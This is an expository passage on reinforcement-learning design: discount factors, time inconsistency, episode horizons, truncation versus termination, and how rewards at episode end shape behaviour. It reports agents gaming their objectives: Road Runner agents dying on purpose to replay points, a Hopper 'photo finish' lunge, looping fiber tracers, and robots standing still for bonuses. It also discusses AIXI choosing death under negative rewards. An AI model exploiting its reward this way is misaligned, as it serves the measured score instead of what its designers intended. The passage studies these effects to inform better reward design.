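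Hyperbolic weights can also satisfy the condition, and so avoid reversals, when they represent an unknown risk that the payment won't be made. Schultheis and colleagues do this by dividing the weight on each future date by the probability of having survived until now. After 30 safe days, the person in the table gives the next day a weight of 7/7.2, so the $110 is worth about $106.90 and waiting is still better. The reversal happens only if the person restarts the clock every day and ignores the evidence about the risk from 30 safe days. The drawback of this consistency is that the best policy depends on how much time has passed, so an agent without a clock can't follow it.

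Inconsistency can greatly reduce the reward an agent earns. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that looks only two steps ahead and can either collect a reward or wait for a larger one. The rewards are 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. At every step the agent plans to wait once and then collect, so it waits forever and earns nothing. An agent that discounts at γ = 0.9 waits twice and collects 3/4. Game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead too, but Lattimore and Hutter say that serious failures seem rare, probably because most games don't reward endless waiting. They also prove that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors in γ, cause only small losses.

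Consistency is worth having, but an agent can consistently follow a bad plan. An agent with γ = 0.1 keeps to its plans but neglects nearly everything beyond the next few steps. Paul Samuelson, who proposed exponential discounting in 1937, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary.

### Discounts that depend on what happens

Strotz's result concerns discounts that depend only on delay. Pitis asked in 2019 what consistency requires if the discount can also depend on the agent's situation and actions. The paper begins with an agent that walks forever along a cliff with a low, a middle and a high path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. The designer values staying on the low path forever at 100, the middle path at 0 and the high path at 50, and also assigns values to some routes that move from one path to another.

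| Route | Designer's value | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low forever | 100 | 100 |
| Middle, then down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Middle for one extra step, then down | 70 | 70 |
| High, then down two levels at once | 70 | 70 |
| High for one extra step, then down two levels | 60 | 60 |
| High forever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle forever | 0 | −20 |

No process with three states and a fixed γ can produce the designer's values. Staying one extra step on the middle path turns a future worth 80 into one worth 70, so the reward for that step must be 70 − 80γ. An extra step on the high path turns a future worth 70 into one worth 60, so its reward must be 60 − 70γ. The middle path's reward is larger by 10 − 10γ, which is positive for every γ below 1. Staying on the middle path forever must therefore score higher than staying on the high path forever, but the designer prefers the high path by 50 points.

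Pitis doesn't claim that anyone has these preferences, only that they are coherent, and tests this with seven axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which allow one number to represent preferences between gambles. The fifth says that two policies are equally good if they lead to the same behavior. The sixth is dynamic consistency, which requires the agent to rank plans for tomorrow in the same order before and after today's action. The seventh requires events in the very distant future to matter less and less. Any preferences that satisfy all seven have the form

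U = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × (expected U afterward),

where both the reward R and the discount Γ can depend on the state s and the action a. The cliff preferences fit this form. For example, a step on the high path can have a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, which add up to 50 over time, while a step on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875.

Γ can even exceed 1. Suppose each attempt to stay on the high path has a 50% chance of ending in a slip to the middle path, where the best future is worth 80. With a reward of 25 and Γ = 1.2, the value of trying to stay is U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 40), which gives 182.5. Each step on the high path gives later rewards more weight, but the chance of still being there shrinks faster, so the expected total stays finite. Earlier work by Meyer and by Epstein had ruled out discounts above 1 by requiring every imaginable sequence of events to have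 a bounded value. Pitis objects that a chess player needn't assign a value to playing the same opening move forever, since no game can go that way.

A fixed γ can still lead to the right behavior. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, some reward function gives the best policy its correct value, but this function may rank worse policies incorrectly. In the cliff example, that matters if a fence later blocks the way to the low path. An agent on the high path that uses the rewards for γ = 0.9 would jump to the middle path and stay there, because −20 is better than −30, even though the designer would have wanted it to stay on the high path.

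### People with different time preferences

A household robot may serve two people, one more patient than the other. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows why their goals are hard to combine, using an agent that can work or play at each step. Playing gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and working gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives 1.00 for playing forever, 3.00 for working forever and 3.20 for playing once and then working forever. The agent therefore plays first and plans to work from the next step on. But it faces the same choice at every step, so it keeps playing and ends up with 1.00, the lowest of the three totals.

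Pitis proves that this problem is general. If individuals' discount factors can differ, no reward that depends only on the present state and action can represent their combined preferences when those preferences must satisfy the standard expected utility axioms and dynamic consistency, and must rank two options equally whenever every individual does.

The solution is for the agent to store a weight for each goal and multiply it by that goal's discount factor after every step. After one round of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working forever is then worth 2.70 and playing once more is worth 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

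This restores consistency but favors the more patient goal. After ten steps, the weight on work is about 357 times the weight on play. This approach also lets the preferences at the first step govern everything that follows, which Pitis calls a dictatorship of the first period. Pitis suggests gradually mixing the current preferences back in, which gives up some consistency to be fairer to later decision-makers. Complete fairness isn't possible either. Pitis cites earlier results showing that no ranking of endless futures can both treat every generation equally and always favor a change that helps someone and hurts nobody.

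The impossibility disappears if everyone has the same discount factor. If Ramsey was right that pure time preference is always a mistake, a designer could ignore the individuals' impatience and give both goals the same γ. But the designer would then overrule what the two people want, which also needs a justification.

### Rewriting the settings as reward

A skeptic might say that none of these settings hides a value, because a designer can rewrite each of them as part of the reward or the environment. This is largely true of discounting. A fixed γ is equivalent to a constant chance that the episode ends at each step, and Lattimore and Hutter note that an environment can express time preference without any discount. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes a designer who gives the agent rewards that already include the discount. At γ = 0.88, the designer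 of the repair robot could set the rewards at 4.40 for the quick fix and 4.22 for the full repair, with no further discount. But the reward would then depend on when the job finishes, so the agent would have to keep track of time. Adding a clock to a task with 1,000 states and 200 steps gives 200,000 combinations of state and time.

White represents the end of an episode as a transition back to a starting state with a discount of zero, so later rewards don't count. The return is the same as before, and the task needs no absorbing state. The discount has to belong to the transition because attaching it to a state can change the task, as it did for the taxi that kept returning to its passenger's platform. A designer can avoid this by adding an artificial state for every transition, but a task with n states and A actions may then need An² + n states, or about 4 million for 1,000 states and 4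 actions.

The skeptic's broadest claim resembles Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, that maximizing the expected total of a single reward signal can capture everything people mean by goals. Bowling and colleagues prove that, under their interpretation, the hypothesis holds for rewards based on the latest step exactly when the goals satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility. Under the fifth, adding the same first step to two possible futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ, which can depend on that step but not on the futures.

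The proof also shows how to recover γ from a designer's preferences. If doing something once is worth 10 and doing it twice in a row is worth 19, the discount for that step is 19/10 − 1 = 0.9. Complete preferences of this kind therefore determine γ, so a designer who has them can't choose it for convenience. Any other value, with the same rewards, represents different preferences.

Some reasonable goals break the axioms. Suppose a taxi must keep its chance of a crash at or below 1%. A fast trip with a 2% risk breaks the limit, so a slow, safe trip is better. But if a coin flip decides whether the taxi makes the trip or stays parked, the fast option's overall risk falls to 1%, which meets the limit, so it becomes the better choice. Under expected utility, such a coin flip can't reverse a preference, so no reward function can represent the limit in every case. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement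 Learning* (2024) adds that a single reward signal can't represent goals that a person considers incomparable.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some other tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. In one example, which Bowling and colleagues discuss, a policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in two states. The reward can't depend on whether the actions differ unless the agent remembers the first one. If a goal satisfies the four standard axioms but not the fifth, a suitable reward always exists, but it may depend on the entire history, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

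The skeptic is right that a designer can often move a value from one setting to another. But the value affects behavior wherever it is, and it is much easier to notice in some settings than in others. A designer who sees 4.40 for a quick fix and 4.22 for a full repair can tell at once that the robot will prefer the quick fix, but would have to calculate this from rewards of 5 and 8 and a γ of 0.88.

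## Episode length and time limits

A discount factor reduces a reward's weight a little with each step of delay. With a time limit, rewards can keep their full weight up to the last step, but any after it don't count. An agent trained to do well over a fixed number of steps, called a *finite horizon*, therefore has no incentive to leave anything in good condition at the end.

### Why a finite horizon uses everything up

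Energy Exemplar's *Storage Optimization*, part of the documentation for the power-planning software PLEXOS, warns that a model that plans for a reservoir one week at a time may use all the available water before the week is over, because water left at the end has no value in the calculation. The documentation calls this problem "end effects".

Suppose a reservoir holds 6 units of water and will get no rain for three weeks, after which it refills. The first unit released each week is worth 10, because it replaces the most expensive power, and each further unit that week is worth 2 less than the one before. The best plan is to release 2 units a week, which is worth 18 a week and 54 in total.

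A model with a two-week horizon releases 3 units in each of the first two weeks instead. This is worth 48 over those two weeks, compared with 36 for the better plan, but it leaves no water for the third. The usual remedy is to give leftover water a value, so that the model saves any unit that would be worth less if released now.

| Value of each leftover unit | Released in week 1 | Released in week 2 | Left for week 3 | Total over three weeks |
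|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 48 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 54 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 48 |

Any value between 6 and 8 leads to the best plan, while a value of 9 makes the model save too much water, which here loses exactly as much value as draining the reservoir. To choose the right value, the planner has to know what water will be worth in the third week, which the short horizon left out. Replanning every week also helps. A model that always plans two weeks ahead but carries out only the first week of each plan releases 3 units and then divides the other 3 between the remaining weeks, for a total of 52.

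There is no discounting in this example, so raising γ wouldn't help.

### Deadlines that belong to the task

Draining the reservoir would be the right plan if engineers were going to demolish the dam after two weeks, but it is a mistake if the dam will stay in use. A time limit can be part of the task, like a delivery deadline, or a designer can add it for another reason, such as restarting a simulated robot from varied positions after 1,000 steps.

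Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with a real deadline needs to see how much time remains, because the best action depends on it.

"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" (Pardo et al., 2018) describes an agent that starts in state A, where it can wait for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and every step there gives a reward of −1. In an episode of ten steps, the best policy is to wait nine times and then jump, for a total of 1. An agent that can't observe the time can't tell the tenth step from the first. If it always jumps from A, its total is −8, so it does better to always wait and earn nothing.

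Another of their examples shows how a deadline affects risk-taking. A car is in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. If it stays, it has a 50% chance of moving up one place on each step. If it overtakes, it has an 80% chance of moving up and a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. The only reward is for reaching the exit.

When the car is one place from the exit with one step left, it should overtake, which succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 50% for waiting. With two steps left, it should wait first, because waiting and then overtaking if necessary succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking immediately. With neither a deadline nor a discount, the car should always stay in the queue, since it will reach the exit eventually. The deadline therefore makes dangerous driving worthwhile, and the reward includes nothing for the people in the oncoming cars. The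 agent that could observe the remaining time learned to time its overtaking accordingly, while agents that couldn't settled on various fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking.

Pardo and colleagues also used PPO to train agents on 19 simulated control tasks, nearly all with a limit of 1,000 steps. Letting the agents observe the remaining time improved scores on several tasks and made training more stable. At γ = 0.99, agents without this information often matched the others at first and then stopped improving. A robot that falls less often reaches the time limit more often, so the same pose is sometimes followed by hundreds of rewards and sometimes by none. At γ = 1, where those missing rewards matter most, training without the remaining time often failed badly.

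Pardo and colleagues note that agents that aren't given the time often still do reasonably well, such as when episodes rarely reach the limit, when γ is low, or when something the agent can see, like the distance it has covered, indicates the time. Hidden limits also affect language models. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* quotes John Schulman of OpenAI, who partly blamed lazy answers on training penalties for exceeding a length limit.

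A clock helps the agent meet the objective it was given, which may not be the one the designer wanted. In a 300-step version of Hopper, a task for a one-legged robot, the agent with a clock learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the end. This gained it a little distance, and the episode ended before it fell. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". It is the best policy for covering ground in 300 steps, but it would be a serious fault in a robot meant to keep hopping.

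### Cutoffs made for convenience

If the robot is supposed to keep going, the learning algorithm should look past the cutoff. In temporal-difference learning, the target for a state's estimated value is just the last reward, r, at a true end. Everywhere else, including at a cutoff, it should be

r + γ × (estimated value of the next state).

*Bootstrapping* means using one estimate to improve another. Pardo and colleagues call its use at a cutoff *partial-episode bootstrapping*. The episode stops, but the estimate still includes the rewards that would probably have followed.

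Treating a cutoff as a true end unintentionally shortens the agent's horizon. For example, suppose a robot earns 1 point per step for hopping steadily, and every hop looks the same to it. At γ = 0.99, hopping forever is worth 100 points. If each episode stops after 200 steps and the algorithm treats the stop as final, one step in 200 seems to end all future reward, which has the same effect as a 0.5% risk of termination per step. The effective discount factor becomes 0.99 × 0.995, or about 0.985, and the estimated value of hopping falls to about 67. The time limit was meant only to vary the robot's experience, but it reduced the effective horizon from the intended 100 steps to about 67.

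Pardo and colleagues used a small grid to compare the possible ways of handling time limits. The agent earns 50 points for reaching one corner and 20 for reaching the opposite corner. It loses 1 point for each move and none for staying still. Episodes begin in a random cell and last at most three steps.

The agent with a clock went to the nearest goal if it had time to get there, and otherwise stayed still to avoid the penalty for useless moves. The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping learned to go to the 50-point goal, which is the best policy if the three-step limit is only a convenience. The standard agent had no clock and treated every cutoff as final. It always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't arrive in time, which is wrong whether the limit is part of the task or only a convenience.

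The standard agent failed because its training mixed two incompatible estimates of a move's value. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 49. From further away, the standard algorithm includes the next cell's value about two-thirds of the time and treats the move as the end of the episode the other third. It therefore values a move toward the larger goal from four steps away at about 12. That move has a negative value under a real three-step deadline, because the goal is out of reach, and a value of about 45 with no deadline. The best policy for the three-step task doesn't need a clock, because an agent that starts too far away can stay where it is.

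Partial-episode bootstrapping had a large benefit on simulated robots too. Hopper agents trained with it on episodes of 200 steps, less than two seconds of simulated time, learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the agent trained with partial-episode bootstrapping reached many more targets than the standard agent.

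The method works well only if the estimate at the cutoff is accurate. If every episode starts in the same place and ends early, the agent may never visit the states needed to check that estimate. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend varying the starting states.

### How software merged the two endings

For years, a common programming interface made this mistake easy. OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, reported the end of an episode with a single signal called "done", which was 1 at an end and 0 otherwise. Programmers often calculated the target as

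r + γ × (1 − done) × (estimated value of the next state),

which removes the future whenever an episode stops for any reason. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a tutorial for Gymnasium, describes this as a common error. Gym did record separately whether a time limit had caused the stop, but programmers had to look for that information. Since version 0.26, the interface has returned two signals, one for termination and one for truncation, and only termination should set the future value to zero.

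Towers and colleagues use a racing example to explain the difference between termination and truncation, which can be illustrated with made-up numbers. Suppose a reckless last lap earns 3 points more than a careful one but leaves the car about to crash, while a car still under control at the finish line can expect 40 more points from further racing. If the finish terminates the episode, future points don't count and the reckless lap is worth 3 points more. If the finish truncates it, the careful lap is worth 37 points more. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that the careful driver earns less within the race itself. Termination therefore suits a designer who wants a lap record, while truncation suits one training a car for everyday use.

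The designer has to choose between termination and truncation, because Gymnasium's default time-limit tool always reports truncation. If a task has a real deadline, the designer must program it as a termination and, as the Farama Foundation advises, include the remaining time in the agent's observations. The tutorial also lists a robot going out of bounds as a possible truncation. Under that label, training still credits the robot with rewards it might have earned beyond the boundary, so the label is a poor choice if the designer wants the robot to stay inside.

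### Hutter's search for a neutral horizon

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, tried to find a horizon that isn't arbitrary, even if every horizon favors some outcomes over others. He was working on AIXI, an idealized agent with unlimited computing power that can learn about any environment a computer program could generate. Hutter wanted a theory with no settings to adjust, and called the horizon AIXI's "only significant arbitrariness". Somebody also chooses the rewards, but Hutter treats them as input from the agent's environment.

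| Horizon | What the agent cares about | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | Every reward up to a known last step | The lifetime is usually unknown |
| Constant γ | Mainly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps | Someone must justify that number |
| Growing with age | About as far ahead as it has already lived, or a fixed multiple of that | A young agent is short-sighted |
| Universal discount | A future that extends faster than any computable function of its age | Nobody can compute the weights exactly |
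| Infinite | Whatever is best for arbitrarily long lifetimes | It may postpone rewards forever |
| Average reward | Only the long-run rate | Any finite period counts for nothing |

A fixed lifetime is correct when people know how long they will run an agent, but Hutter points out that this often depends on how well the agent performs. Hutter also describes a horizon that grows with the agent's age, in which a reward at step k has a weight of k^(−α). With α = 2, an agent at step 100 gives a reward at step 141 about half the weight of an immediate one, and at step 1,000 it does the same for a reward at step 1,414. Hutter compares this with people, who at the age of k years seldom plan more than another k years ahead, and thinks a growing horizon might meet every practical need.

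Hutter nevertheless prefers the universal discount, which weights step k by 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the number k. A designer who wants a more impatient agent can get one by shrinking the later rewards. With the universal discount, the theory has no adjustable horizon, but the designer then decides how impatient the agent is when setting the rewards.

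Hutter shows that an infinite horizon, which looks like the most neutral choice, can make an agent postpone reward forever. In his example, an agent earns l days of holiday for every √l consecutive days of work, and gets 1 point for each day off. With a lifetime of 110 days, it should work for 10 days and then rest for 100. With 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. The longer its lifetime, the longer it should work before resting, so an agent with no last day works forever and scores zero. Alternating two days of work with four days off would have given it points on two-thirds of its days. The agent in the previous section also waited forever, though it could see only two steps ahead, so extending the horizon doesn't reliably prevent endless postponement.

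Hutter left open whether the choice of horizon is a central problem for any AI system that plans, or hardly matters as long as the horizon is very long and simple to describe.

### The horizon as a policy choice

Gilbert and colleagues start from how the choice of horizon affects people. Their self-driving car brakes too late with a short horizon and drives too slowly with a long one, and they conclude that neither is inherently better. A horizon of a few seconds covers reactions to signs and obstacles, a longer one covers merging and overtaking, and an even longer one covers the whole route. As the horizon grows, the car's decisions involve more of the road network, and the designer takes on responsibilities that used to belong to public authorities. The paper also cites research in which a longer horizon made a recommendation system respond to what keeps video makers, as well as viewers,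 on a platform. Planning that far ahead requires information about more people, and Gilbert and colleagues worry that this information will pass between groups that existing norms keep apart.

The two driving failures may need different corrections. The slow car may be slow because its reward ignores the drivers stuck behind it, in which case the designer could correct the reward and keep the long horizon. The late braking is harder to correct through the reward, because a penalty for braking hard has no influence until the stop sign comes within the car's horizon.

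*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a documentation template meant to bring such choices into the open. Its six parts cover basic details, the purpose of the optimization, the institutions and people affected, technical implementation, evaluation, and maintenance. Developers are asked for the planning horizon in both the second and fourth parts. The template has no separate entry for the discount factor, time limits or what ends an episode, so a developer could complete it without revealing whether a cutoff counted as a true end. It differs from other AI documentation mainly in having a change log, which developers would keep updating after release as they learned how the system behaved.

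Gilbert and colleagues hoped that trade regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups would use the reports. They wrote four examples, on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 (with help from Meta's designers), the game-playing system MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and the traffic project Flow.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) names the idea among the leading proposals for documentation, although its own list of what companies should disclose doesn't mention horizons. Nathan Lambert, one of the proposal's originators, teaches the method in a Hugging Face course unit, *Brief introduction to RL documentation*. The main obstacle, he writes, is that the most influential systems belong to private companies that face little regulation, so "the burden of documentation falls on the public". The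 public would have to document these systems without knowing their settings.

As of January 2026, the Reward Reports website was still advertising for interns and named no company that had adopted the reports. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) reviewed the system cards that AI developers publish about their products and still called for "living" cards that record changes between releases.

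## Conditions that end an episode

The agent receives no reward after an episode ends, so the future return from that point is zero, whether the agent has finished its job or driven off a cliff. If the expected return from continuing is positive, the best policy is to avoid ending the episode, and if it is negative, the best policy is to end it as soon as possible.

### Adding a constant to every reward

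It is natural to think that only the differences between rewards matter, so that adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. This is true if episodes never end. Suppose a designer adds c to every reward. An episode of T steps that used to have a return of G now has a return of

G + c + γc + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = G + c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

If the episode never ends, the extra term is c/(1 − γ) for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The ranking also stays the same if all episodes have the same length. But if the agent's actions affect T, a positive c favors long episodes and a negative c favors short ones. At γ = 1, the extra term is cT.

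Suppose a delivery robot with γ = 0.99 earns 10 points for delivering a package, which takes ten steps and ends the episode. It could also end the episode on the first step by driving down a flight of stairs, or circle the block forever. All other rewards are zero until the designer adds a constant.

| Constant added per step | Drive down the stairs | Deliver the package | Circle forever | Best choice |
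|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | −1.2 | −2.3 | −120 | Stairs |
| 0 | 0 | 9.1 | 0 | Deliver |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 11.0 | 20 | Circle |

A constant reward of just over 0.1 per step, about 1% of the reward for a delivery, is enough to make the robot circle forever. Designers often add constants like this, such as a small penalty per step to make an agent hurry or a small bonus per step for staying upright.

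A designer who wants to add c without changing the ranking can also add a final reward of c/(1 − γ), given one step after the episode's last ordinary reward. This replaces the constants that the agent misses by ending early. In the first row of the table, all three returns would then be 120 lower than with no constant, and delivery would still be best. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the ranking, because the value of ending stays at zero.

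### Agents that avoid or seek death

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows the same effect in AIXI, the idealized agent for which Hutter had sought a neutral horizon. AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1. If it gives one possible observation a probability of 0.5 and the only other one 0.3, then 0.2 is missing. The paper interprets the missing part as the probability of death, meaning that the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. It proves that death in this sense has the same value as entering a permanent state with zero reward. The zero follows from how the agent calculates expected reward, so nobody has to program it.

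For an agent that already knows how its environment works, the choice between living and dying can depend on the sign of the rewards, because death is worth 0. If rewards are never negative, the agent never chooses certain, immediate death when some other action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, it chooses death whenever it can. For example, if the agent's average reward is 0.5 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, staying alive is worth 50. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes staying alive worth −50, while death is still worth 0.

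These results apply only when death is certain and all rewards have the same sign. An agent with positive rewards may still risk death for a better future. If the safe option is worth 50, a 10% risk of death is worth taking when the future after surviving it is worth more than about 55.6.

AIXI has to learn about its environment, but it can't learn from its own death. Whenever it survives a risk, it gives more weight to theories in which there was no risk. Martin and colleagues proved that its estimate of the probability of dying on the path it actually takes falls to zero, whatever the true probability is. It may still expect to die if it does something it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff. So positive rewards don't make AIXI careful about dangers it has already survived many times.

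Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safeguard, because an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge that such an agent would be dangerous and would need a safe way to destroy itself.

### Survival bonuses and game lives

Many simulated robots receive a bonus for every step on which they haven't fallen over. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) calculates that a humanoid in OpenAI Gym could earn nearly 5,000 points by standing still for 1,000 steps. The paper's training method tended to find policies that stood still, so the researchers subtracted the bonus during training.

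*Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker, then tested the policies without the bonus. The bonus of 1 worked best. The walker fell forward when the bonus was too small and stood still when it was too large. The paper describes both failures as local optima, which are policies that no small change improves. The experiment therefore shows what agents learn in practice, which may differ from the best possible policy.

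A rule that ends the episode when a robot falls can also affect how the robot learns to move. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a humanoid walking task that ends when the robot drops below a certain height, which saves computing time. In 2024, Batra and colleagues removed this rule and ran an algorithm that searches for many different gaits. The humanoid learned to move forward without using its feet. The reward was for moving forward, so the height rule had made walking upright part of the task.

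In some video games, an agent can learn most of what it needs from when the episode ends. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) points out that a reward of 1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score in Breakout. The player has to keep a ball in play to break bricks, so an agent that survives longer also breaks more of them. If the rewards are negative instead, the agent tries to lose as quickly as possible.

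Burda and colleagues tested whether agents could learn from curiosity alone, meaning a reward for seeing things they fail to predict. An end signal can leak information about the task, so they removed it, and death only sent the agent back to the start of the game. The agents still avoided dying, because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well. One version scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and the death signal can't explain its success. End signals can leak information in the same way when an agent learns its rewards from people.

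*Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) treats each lost life as the end of an episode. With this change, the agent's average score in Breakout rose much faster. Almost all Atari games give positive rewards, so ending the episode in effect penalizes the agent for losing a life, even though the game deducts no points for it.

It is less clear whether an agent that is exploring should treat death as final. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a player attempting a difficult jump to a secret room. If everything after "game over" counts as zero, the player may be too cautious, since failing only means replaying the beginning. But if the game's points keep counting after "game over", an agent could collect an early reward, die deliberately and repeat this forever. The paper therefore ends the game's rewards at "game over" but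 lets the curiosity rewards continue. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are hard to find, agents trained this way explored more rooms than agents for which both kinds of reward ended, though their average scores were similar.

According to *Trial without Error* (2017), by Saunders and colleagues, agents playing Road Runner, a game about a bird chased by a coyote, learn to get themselves killed on the first level at exactly the right moment to replay part of it. They earn more points there than on level two, which takes a long time to master. An agent that dies loses a life, but the game continues, so it still gets the points from the replay. If the designer treated each lost life as the end of the episode, those points would no longer count and the agent would have no reason to die for them.

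### Fiber-tracing agents that avoid finishing

In some tasks, the agent is supposed to reach an endpoint but earns reward for every step before it gets there. In *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography*, Théberge, Descoteaux and colleagues (2023) trained agents to trace nerve fibers through brain scans. An agent earns up to 1 point per step for moving smoothly along the local direction of the fibers. The episode ends if the trace leaves the white matter, bends too sharply or gets too long. A complete trace should end in the grey matter, but the agent stops earning points when it gets there because it has left the white matter.

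Théberge and colleagues explain that agents may instead turn around and loop through the white matter. The agent loses some reward while turning, because it isn't following the fibers, but it earns more by tracing back in the other direction. Suppose the turn takes three steps at −0.5 points each, and the agent then earns 1 point per step for 20 steps. The loop is worth about 16.2 at γ = 0.99 and about 2.6 at γ = 0.85. At γ = 0.5 it is worth about −0.6, so ending the trace is better.

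Most of the agents in the study used an unusually low γ, between 0.5 and 0.85. Théberge and colleagues chose these values because they produced the most valid connections of the settings tried, and only afterwards suggested that a low γ might have helped by discouraging loops. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their earlier work had suggested that a higher γ was generally better, though it tried no value below 0.85.

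The agents also tended to avoid the edges of the white matter, probably because one wrong step there could end the trace, so their traces covered less of the fiber bundles than those of a standard method without learning. Rewarding agents for reaching the grey matter is a more direct solution, but the right amount is hard to find. A bonus of 10 points increased the share of valid connections on two datasets but reduced coverage, while a bonus of 100 made both worse.

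### How bad a crash has to be

In a driving task, a crash ends the episode, and the designer has to decide how large the penalty should be. Knox and colleagues found that seven of nine driving reward functions score a crash halfway through a trip above staying parked. This can easily happen when the car earns reward for progress. If a full trip earns 100 points and a parked car earns 0, a crash halfway earns 50 minus the penalty, so any penalty below 50 makes the crash score higher than staying parked.

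The other two reward functions rank the parked car higher, but their crash penalties may still be too small. To check this, Knox and colleagues calculate an *indifference point*, which is the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

score for parking = p × (score for arriving) + (1 − p) × (score for crashing).

Suppose a 10-kilometer trip scores 100 for a safe arrival, −900 for a crash halfway and 0 for staying parked. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected score when p, the probability of a safe arrival, is 0.9, or nine safe trips for every crash. That is one crash every 95 kilometers, including the half trip before the crash, and any safer car scores better by driving. To require a million kilometers between crashes, the designer would have to lower the score for a crash to about −10 million.

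None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest scored driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as these teenagers. The teenagers' crash rate is a rough estimate, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of 2,000 to change the conclusion. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

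A beginning driver crashes constantly, so a realistic crash penalty might teach it never to move. That is a possible reason to keep the penalty small, but Knox and colleagues reply that designers can instead start with a driver that is already fairly good, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driver improves.

The indifference points assume no discounting, although nearly all of these projects used it in training. Discounting can change the result in either direction. Suppose the trip above takes 1,000 steps, the crash comes after 500 and γ is 0.99. If all 100 points come on arrival, discounting shrinks them much more than it shrinks the crash penalty, and the indifference point rises from 9 safe trips per crash to about 1,370. Suppose instead that the car earns 0.1 points per step and the crash penalty is 950. The undiscounted scores are still 100 and −900,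 but the discounted score for the crash is about +3.7, so training can teach the car to prefer a trip that ends in a crash to staying parked.

### Ending episodes to enforce limits

If future reward is positive, ending the episode is a punishment, and designers can use it to enforce limits. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot with more than 60 limits, including limits on the force on its joints and feet. When the robot breaks a limit, the algorithm calculates a probability δ that all reward stops, starting with the current step. Larger violations give a higher δ. The algorithm multiplies the reward from that step on by 1 − δ, so a violation with δ = 0.25 reduces that reward from 80 to 60. The simulation continues, so the robot can still learn to recover.

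This works only if the robot's expected future reward is positive. If it were −80, the same violation would gain the robot 20. Chane-Sane and colleagues therefore assume that rewards are never negative. They also cite an earlier proof that ending the episode at any violation produces a policy that respects the limits, if the lowest reward is high enough. The designer can ensure this by adding a constant to every reward, deliberately using the same effect that made the delivery robot go in circles.

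Ending the reward at every violation failed completely. An untrained robot always breaks at least one limit, which probably left it with nothing to learn from. The robot did learn when most violations ended the reward with a probability of at most 5% early in training and 25% later. In simulation, it exceeded its joint-force limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for another method, and earned more reward. The real robot got past obstacles such as stairs and a high platform in 79% of attempts.

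Chane-Sane and colleagues applied limits on the robot's walking style, such as keeping its body level, only on even ground. When they applied these limits everywhere, the success rate fell to 34%, because a robot has to tilt its body to climb. The designer therefore has to know when each limit should apply.

Sometimes a person decides when to end the episode. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, consider a passenger who may stop a self-driving car after too much uncomfortable driving. Each action has a cost to the passenger, which the car can't observe, and the chance of being stopped on a given step is

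1/(1 + e^(b − total cost so far)),

where b represents the passenger's patience. With b = 6, the chance is about 0.25% if the total cost is 0, 12% if it is 4 and 88% if it is 8. Good driving can have a negative cost, which makes up for earlier mistakes. If every action costs nothing, the chance of being stopped is constant and acts like a fixed discount factor of about 0.9975.

The car learns the costs from when the passenger does and doesn't stop it. It learns little when the total cost is very high or very low, because one more jolt then hardly changes the chance of being stopped. The best policy depends on the total so far, so the car has to keep track of it. In driving simulations, Tennenholtz and colleagues' method did much better than simply penalizing the car for being stopped.

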